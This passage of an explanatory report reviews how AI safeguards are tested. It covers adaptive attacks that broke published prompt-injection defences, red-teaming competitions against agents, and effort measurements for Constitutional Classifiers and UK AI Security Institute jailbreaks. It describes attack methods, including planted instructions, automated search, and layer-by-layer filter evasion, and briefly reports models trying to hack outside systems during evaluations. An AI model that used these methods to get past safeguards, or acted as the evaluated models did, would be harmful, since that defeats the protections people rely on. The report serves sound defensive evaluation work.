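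Umpires can have good reasons to overrule a result. An exercise may bring together thousands of people for a few weeks, and if the fleet is sunk on the first day, most of them have nothing left to practise. The umpires may also have made a gross error. Hanson says many war-game theorists think umpires may change an outcome in such cases, provided they record what they changed and why. He thinks that failing to record what caused the original outcome often does more harm than the intervention.

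His main example is the Japanese navy's war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which officials twice rejected outcomes they found inconvenient. In the best-known incident, the umpires ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers, but a senior admiral reduced the number of hits so that only one sank. That carrier later rejoined the game for its next stage. It was reasonable to continue the game, because it also covered operations planned for after Midway. But the planners did not properly work out what to do if American carriers appeared early, and in the battle a month later American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

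Organisers can also check whether their rules decide the result by scoring the same moves under two sets of rules that informed people consider plausible. For Yarnell's raids, they could have used the umpires' loss rates and then Yarnell's. If Blue had kept control of the air under both, the dispute over anti-aircraft fire would not have mattered. If the winner had changed, the exercise could not have shown who would have won, and the Army and Navy would have known to measure how often their guns hit aircraft before drawing conclusions about Oahu's defence.

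## What have strong attacks shown about published defences for language models?

In several of the military exercises, people with a stake in the result helped to set the rules. Similarly, the people who propose an AI safeguard usually choose the attacks they test it with. Many have reported that almost no attack succeeded. When other researchers attacked the same safeguards with more effort, they often succeeded more than nine times in ten. But the difference depends on the underlying model, the attacker and how researchers count successes. The largest study also left out a type of defence that might have withstood the attacks.

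### Some history: image classifiers

The same thing had happened earlier in research on image classifiers, programs that label the contents of a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The usual attack calculates how each small change to the picture would affect the classifier's error (the gradient) and repeatedly changes the picture to increase that error.

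Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness. This stopped the standard attack program, but most of the classifiers were still easy to fool. The researchers averaged over the randomness or approximated the step that had no usable gradient, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

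The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. The better of the two still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its makers' claims. They also suggested checking the attack program by letting it change a picture without limit. It should then always succeed, so if it fails, the program is faulty. Kaur's positive control serves the same purpose.

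Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined 13 newer defences and broke all of them, at least in part. Often the original researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues thought some versions of the techniques might still help, but that nobody could claim so without a stronger test.

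According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still protects image classifiers against adaptive attacks, but it makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures and works poorly for large models. Other defences are mathematically proven to work, but typically only against changes so small that an attacker could make larger ones without a person noticing.

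### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published a similar study of language models. They chose 12 defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
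- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate models that look for signs of an attack.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check and rely on the attacker not knowing about it.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first was GCG, the gradient-based program, which they used only against RPO. Nasr and colleagues consider such programs unreliable on text. The second was a language model with no safety training, trained to attack by reinforcement learning. In each session it had five tries at an attack and received a score after each one, and the researchers then retrained it to favour whatever had scored well. The third was a search program that kept a pool of promising attacks and had a language model rewrite them, with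 a limit of 800 queries for each scenario. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement-learning program succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. GCG succeeded against RPO 96% of the time. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning program got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

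The search program and the human contestants attacked the other eight defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks and reads material containing planted instructions. The table compares the search program with a static test, here a single standard attack text that comes with the benchmark. It covers two of the four models the researchers defended in this way.

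| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

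MetaSecAlign is missing from the table because it is itself a model. Its makers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search program reached 96%. Adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign produced the largest gap, with the static attack succeeding 1% of the time and the search 99%. The model, defence and tasks were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the attacker.

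The study's well-known attack success rate of more than 90% does not hold for GPT-5 Mini. The static attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. The search program succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting (about 60 and 38 of the 80 test cases). Spotlighting therefore seems to have helped on this model, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. They expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, which is plausible because results varied a lot between runs, but they did not test it.

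The results for MELON help separate the effect of the attacker's effort from the effect of knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, planted instructions probably caused it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. Searching for attacks without knowledge of the defence raised that by 53 percentage points, to 76%. Knowing how MELON worked added another 19 points, because the search program then found instructions that took effect only in the first run.

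The comparison between people and programs is less clear. In 29 scenarios that both attacked, the search program succeeded in 69%, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario. But up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and the program had a single run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A large group of people is clearly a stronger attacker than one run of this program, but the result doesn't show that a typical skilled person is.

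Zhan, Fang and colleagues had found such gaps earlier in 2025, before Nasr and colleagues. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of eight defences.

Nasr and colleagues do not rank the defences. They say that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, and that developers should not treat resistance to these particular attacks as a goal. A developer who trained a filter on the search program's output would probably block that output but learn little about how well the filter would work against a different attacker.

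### Defences that restrict what an agent can do

The 12 defences are not a representative sample. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences, which include CaMeL, IPIGuard and Tool Filter, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. An agent with such a defence uses only the user's request to decide which actions to take, before it reads any untrusted material. If a user asks for a summary of today's e-mail, the plan contains only reading and summarising, so a planted instruction to delete a file can't add a deletion to the plan.

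This is a good reason not to spend computing time on those scenarios, but it means the study attacked only defences it had some chance of breaking. Athalye and colleagues made a similar choice in 2018, when they set aside two defences with mathematical proofs. So the fact that the study broke all 12 defences is not evidence that every kind of defence would be broken.

The guarantee has limits. An agent can't plan ahead if the user asks it to carry out whatever a colleague's message requests, because the plan depends on the message. Planted text may also mislead the agent without adding an action, for instance by supplying a false date for a calendar entry. Nasr and colleagues say that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. They recommend testing them on tasks where the agent's next step partly depends on what it reads. Passing such a test would be much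 better evidence than passing one in which the attack could not have worked.

Some weaker defences have also helped against attackers who adapt. PIGuard limited the search program's success rate to between 49% and 71%, depending on the model, but greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The image-classifier defences that lasted also had drawbacks.

### When the attacker can try again

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much learning from failure helps an attacker. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each attacked all three, including themselves, in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make the defender reveal a password. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and won if any of them succeeded. It remembered earlier rounds, while the defender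 started afresh each round.

In the first round, attackers beat Claude and GPT-5.4 in none of the contests and Gemini in 1.0%. Over 15 rounds, they beat Claude in 7.9%, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%. (Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rates were still rising at the fifteenth round, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

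The extra tries alone don't explain the increase. In three of the scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none, although both had 15 tries. Memory helped the defender too. In another comparison, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each round, but only 17 of 54 when the defender could see the earlier rounds. A real attacker can often remove that advantage by opening a new conversation.

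The benchmark's design partly explains the size of the first contrast. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, and a scenario in which attacks always succeeded in the first round would have been less useful to them. The defenders also had no real tools, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack. The results are good evidence that a test that allows only one try can miss weaknesses, but the rates don't apply to other tasks.

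In the same experiments, a simple defence partly worked. The researchers added a paragraph instructing the defender to prefer its original task when later material contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's wins fell from 110 to 70 in 270 contests, but this total hides large differences between scenarios. In two scenarios where the attacker pretended to have authority, wins fell from 13 of 45 and 10 of 45 to none. By the formula for clean results, this puts an upper bound of about 6% on the attacker's win rate in each of the two, provided the contests were independent. In the password scenario, the attacker still won 18 of 45 contests, the same as without the added paragraph.

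### A public competition against 13 models

Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security contests, held a larger test with human contestants in late 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to design the analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The research team also included staff from the UK AI Security Institute and from several companies whose models were in the contest. The organisers hid the models' names from the contestants to reduce bias.

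For three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read while it used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the message.

Contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. They broke all 13 models. The attack success rate, which Dziemian and colleagues define as successes divided by all attempts, submitted or not, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with little sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

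The attackers had more information than most real ones. They could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, including details that a real attacker would have to discover. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. This is reasonable for ordinary attackers, who know less. A skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often, because the rates average over everyone who entered, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

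After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed set of attacks can therefore make a model look more robust than it is if the attacks were developed against weaker models. A developer who tested Claude with the Qwen attacks would have seen a perfect score, even though contestants had beaten Claude by attacking it directly.

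These figures describe models from 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a company that develops AI models, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, with newer models as targets.

### When can two success rates be compared?

The success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 99% for Spotlighting do not by themselves show that one safeguard is about 200 times better than the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why such comparisons often fail. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the survival rate of future patients. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are answers to the same question and each rate measures its probability accurately.

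Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure on the first condition is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request and picked the most promising one, while for the other, GCG, they generated only one. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this mismatch to judging a new drug by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three.

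They also tested repeated sampling without a jailbreak, generating 50 answers to each of 160 requests from Llama 2 7B, an older model, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The numbers in this table come from the agent competition. The safeguard in each column is the model's own trained resistance to planted instructions, and it is the same in every row.

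| What counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of goals that at least one attempt achieved | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Share of replayed attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

The attack success rate against Claude is 70 times higher when counted by goal than when counted by attempt, and Claude's advantage over Gemini shrinks from 17 times to less than three. Both rates are valid. The rate per attempt measures the risk from an attacker who plants one text and doesn't try again, while the rate per goal measures the risk from a group that wants a particular action and can keep trying.

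Calculating one of these rates from the other requires knowing how the successes were distributed. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude, an average of about 324 per goal. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have achieved about 30 of the 37 goals, but they achieved 13. Claude's weaknesses were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and a company that uses it for other tasks may face less risk than the average.

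The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Across all 13 models, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of those that contestants chose to submit. The rates were also lower because contestants had to hide the attack from the user. Gemini took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its official rate.

Even with the same counting rule, the judge's mistakes can make a success rate misleading. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first, the judge correctly counts 76% of successes but also counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each system, yet the second looks considerably less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's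 errors separately for each system and each attack method. Attack programs can also exploit a judge. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a published test treated as forbidden, and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

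Differences between the attackers can distort a comparison just as badly. In one task of the human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% when PromptGuard was in place. Probably, different people attempted the two versions, or people reused on the second what they had learned on the first. A filter that only blocks suspicious text is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed to assign contestants to the two versions at random.

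## How much effort does it take to break deployed AI safeguards?

Attackers who always defeat a safeguard may need ten minutes or a month to do it, and their success rate is 100% either way. Companies and institutes have therefore begun to measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. Their figures range from ten minutes to thousands of hours, partly because they time different things.

### What the clock measures

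The obvious measure of a human attacker's effort is hours of work, but these are hard to record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of filters made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers divided usage logs into short intervals and counted every interval in which a participant sent something. They then adjusted the totals using the hours that participants reported in a survey, which may have made the estimates too high. For automated attacks, researchers can count queries or measure processor time, though neither includes the work of designing the attack program.

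A group's total hours also differ from the time one person needs to break a safeguard. If 100 people work for ten hours each and one of them succeeds, the test took 1,000 hours, but the successful attacker needed only ten. The total shows how thoroughly the group searched for a weakness, not how long a skilled misuser would have to work.

Attackers who stop before succeeding are the hardest to include in an estimate of effort. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown only that a break would take them longer than that. Leaving such people out of the average makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, while assuming they could never succeed makes it look stronger. Medical researchers use survival analysis to solve the same problem when a patient leaves a drug trial alive.

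### A curve of success against effort

The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each attacker only for as long as they keep working. Each time someone succeeds, it multiplies the estimated share of attackers who have not yet succeeded by

1 − *d*/*n*

where *n* is the number still working just before that moment and *d* the number who succeed at it. In this invented example, ten people attack a safeguard for up to 50 hours.

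| Hours worked | Still working just before | What happens | Estimated share who succeed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | One breaks the safeguard | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | Three give up | 10% |
| 20 | 6 | One breaks it | 25% |
| 30 | 5 | Two give up | 25% |
| 40 | 3 | One breaks it | 50% |
| 50 | 2 | The test ends | 50% |

At 20 hours, one of the six remaining attackers succeeds, so the share of attackers who have not yet succeeded falls from 90% to 75% (90% × 5/6). At 40 hours it falls to 50%, so the estimated median time to a break is 40 hours. The three successful attackers took less than 22 hours on average, so reporting only that average would make the safeguard look about half as durable.

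The estimate assumes that the people who gave up would have done as well as those who stayed. If they left because they were making no progress, the curve rises too steeply. The estimate is also very uncertain with so few people. A standard 95% confidence interval for the final 50% runs from about 17% to 92%.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to automated attacks on AI agents. The attacking program drew up a plan for getting an agent to carry out a harmful task step by step, and pursued it for up to ten turns of conversation. If the plan failed, the program tried another, up to ten plans in total. The study measured effort in plans rather than hours. Because every unsuccessful run continued to the ten-plan limit, the curve shows the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded after each plan.

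The curve still shows more than a final success rate. Suppose an attacker breaks one model on half of all tasks with the first plan and succeeds on no further tasks, but breaks a second model on half of all tasks only with the tenth and last plan. Both curves end at 50%. Talokar and colleagues add up the height of the curve at each plan, which gives 5 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

After ten plans, the attack had succeeded on about 29% of requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85% with Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model. The 176 requests were variants of only 44 tasks, so the results are less precise than they would be with 176 unrelated tasks. The researchers also scored how much of each harmful task the agent carried out. Claude's score was 16% for a single direct request, 28% after five plans and 32% after ten, so the last five plans added little.

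Survival analysis can also compare conditions by their hazard, which here is the chance that the next plan succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 44% and 74% of the hazard in English. A longer time to a break is evidence about a safeguard only if the safeguard caused the delay. The conversations suggest a different cause here, since the agent often tried to help but used its tools badly.

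### Anthropic's prototype filters

Constitutional Classifiers are two filters around a language model. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about what to allow and block.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning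 which of their answers had passed.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, or about 26 hours each. The 90% confidence interval for the total is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and Anthropic's publicity uses the conservative end, "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions.

The result would have been less impressive under a looser counting rule, since nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail threshold. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues set a high bar because they think a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making such a weapon. In their rough model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If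 a project needs ten such answers and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Someone who already knows most of the procedure and needs help with two steps would get both answers 36% of the time.

The researchers also thought that many of the answers that passed were less useful than their scores implied. The scoring system gave too much credit when some participants reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and when others elicited very long answers that picked up points through their length.

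One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak because a software fault had let participants read up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not blame the filter, but someone misusing the system would still have got the text, so a claim about the whole system would have to count this as a break.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have deployed it.

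### The public demonstration of February 2025

The researchers then built a version practical enough to use. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with prepared jailbreaks, it cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

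From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by filters of this kind. Contestants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own account, reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four contestants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case.

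Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, an average of about 11 hours each. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count may exclude everyone who failed it. If so, the typical contestant was less successful, and perhaps less persistent, than these figures suggest.

The later filters were probably somewhat easier to get past than the prototype, since they refused so much less. But the fact that they were broken and the prototype was not doesn't show this by itself, because the contest conditions also helped attackers. The contest had eight questions instead of ten, and an automated grader told contestants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real misuser would not know. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the filters. Money may have mattered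 too, because Anthropic announced its prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, identified two general weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer from a filter that saw only the answer. But two such attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions, from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduced accuracy less.

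The developers replaced the separate filters with one that reads the request and answer together. This took more compute, so they put a low-compute filter in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the model's internal state, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate filter.

Participants in a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, attacked all four designs. In the table, a break is "high-risk" if a single method got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Computing power is shown relative to the original design.

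| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that sees request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

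Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk break took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions. Testers had found four such methods against the original design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the single combined filter, after 100 hours.

The savings in computing are large and well supported, but the gain in strength from one design to the next is much less certain. If the final version were no better than the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk breaks on average, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the original design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. Anthropic also changed the programme for the last two designs, replacing four of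 the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks.

The discovery times cover only the attackers who succeeded, a flaw that survival analysis corrects. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query because it depends less on how much testing each design received. A fuller report would give a survival curve that included the hours of everyone who failed.

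How well a safeguard holds up depends on who attacks it. According to a footnote, no participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The single break in 1,736 hours therefore can't rule out that similar experts would defeat the final version too.

### The UK AI Security Institute's timings

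Experts at the UK AI Security Institute have attacked many companies' models. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but some now take much longer to find. For requests about biological misuse, the time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies described an increase from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, which fits that figure.

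Seven hours is not long for a determined attacker, but a safeguard that takes that long to break would stop the 900 of the 1,000 hypothetical misusers who give up within an hour, even if they were as skilled as the institute's experts.

The increase does not apply to everything a model might refuse. Davies gave the example of one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Conflicting reports of how long a model's safeguards held could therefore both be right. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

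More capable models generally weren't much harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate filters and extra training. That is plausible, and it means a company can't count on its next model being harder to break just because it is more capable.

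The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two models, so it isn't an average for the industry. The institute's experts also gain experience with each model they attack. If they used better methods on the later model, the increase understates how much the safeguards have improved.

These timings are consistent with the much larger totals from Anthropic's programmes, which ran to thousands of hours. The institute timed specialists until they succeeded, whereas Anthropic added up the hours of hundreds of people, most of whom failed. A safeguard could easily withstand 1,700 hours of a crowd's attempts and still be broken by a specialist in a day.

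### What attackers learn from a refusal

A system with several layers can reveal which layer stopped an attack, which lets the attacker work on one layer at a time. Similarly, a combination lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, a thief needs at most 300 tries.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a system they built from open-weight models, with one filter before the main model and another after it. A standard attack, which rephrases requests to make them more persuasive, never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful questions. They then designed an attack that targeted the layers one at a time, using the system's responses to tell which layer had blocked each attempt. This attack succeeded on 71% of the questions.

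They also developed an attack on a different system, which they fully controlled, and transferred it to the target, where it succeeded on 33% of the questions. The transfer was meant to represent an attacker who can't tell which layer caused a refusal.

The drop from 71% to 33% is only a rough measure of how much that information helps an attacker. The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the staged attack. The two attacks also used different methods and very different amounts of computing, about 507 processor-hours versus 15. To save time, the researchers chose the components of the transferred attack by testing them against individual layers of the target, which a real attacker in that position could not do. The rise from 0% to 71% is also a rough comparison, because the standard attack was not designed to get past filters.

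Like the defences Nasr and colleagues broke, this one had scored well against a standard attack despite a serious weakness. McKenzie and colleagues had even favoured the defence by letting it refuse 15% of harmless requests. They conclude that a time-limited contest of human attackers, like the one Sharma and colleagues ran, may be a fair test of security against attackers of low or medium sophistication but could severely overestimate security against better ones.

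Their results may not apply to every product. The transferred attack would not have worked on a filter that reads the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. But they report that attacking components separately also exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. At the time, Anthropic's interface revealed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer which one had done so in GPT-5 from indirect signs.

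Companies can easily hide which safeguard layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every request through all the layers, so that the time taken to refuse doesn't reveal which layer blocked it. A company that makes these changes should repeat its tests, since attackers who relied on the old signals would now need more effort.

### GPT-6 Astra and tests with safeguards switched off

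OpenAI also uses layers of safeguards against people who want a model's help with hacking. Its *Path to Astra*, which describes preparations for the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, lists trained refusals, filters, and later detection of misuse. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second-hand account, Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreak attempts and Sol refused 59%.

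If those figures are right, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average against Astra and between two and three against Sol, but only if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In practice, some methods fail however often an attacker repeats them, and one that works may work every time. A refusal rate therefore can't replace a measurement of how much effort a break takes. Its meaning also depends on which layers were active during the test.

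Evaluators sometimes switch the filters off to find out what a model can do or is inclined to do without them. Suppose Astra completes a simulated cyber attack in 40% of runs with its filters off. This result shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, and what someone might get by stealing the model or bypassing every filter. It does not show that 40% of misusers would succeed against the product, because they would first have to get past the filters and avoid detection.

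Tests of a model's own conduct don't measure how hard its safeguards are to break. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, amid a series of cases in which models tried to break into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The finding is serious, but it doesn't show how long a misuser would need to get past either company's filters. OpenAI similarly warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

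Testers learn the most from switching safeguards off when they also run the same attacks with them on. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random sample of the prompts from their expert programme. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with trained refusals. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%, so most of the reduction came from the filters. But 16% is surprisingly low for a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. About 84% of the attacks failed even without safeguards, so a reader who saw only the 0.5% figure might wrongly credit the safeguards with stopping 99.5% of them.

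## Who actually attacks AI safeguards, and how?

Nearly all the data on how long AI safeguards take to break and how often attacks succeed comes from specialists, bounty hunters and attack programs. How well these figures reflect a safeguard's performance in use depends on how closely real misusers resemble those attackers. Long before chatbots became popular, some researchers doubted that the two were similar.

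### The case that test attackers are unrealistic

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers and similar programs. Nearly all of these papers assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Many tested their defences with a program that computes gradients. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work within such limits, and found none. In the usual example, someone subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but a vandal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. People who stream a boxing match illegally get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers don't mind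 the altered picture.

The test attacker was therefore unrealistic. It had mathematical tools that vandals and pirates don't use, but it couldn't make the large, obvious changes that they make. A defence could pass the test and still fail against someone who covers the sign with a bag.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) supports the claim in its title with evidence from actual attacks. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They also examined about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the few that the researchers studied more closely used decades-old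 tricks.

Their explanation is that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so real attackers choose the one that works with the fewest. If that is right, a safeguard's failure against a resource-intensive attack may harm nobody, and the developer would do better to spend its money defending against attacks that need few resources. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

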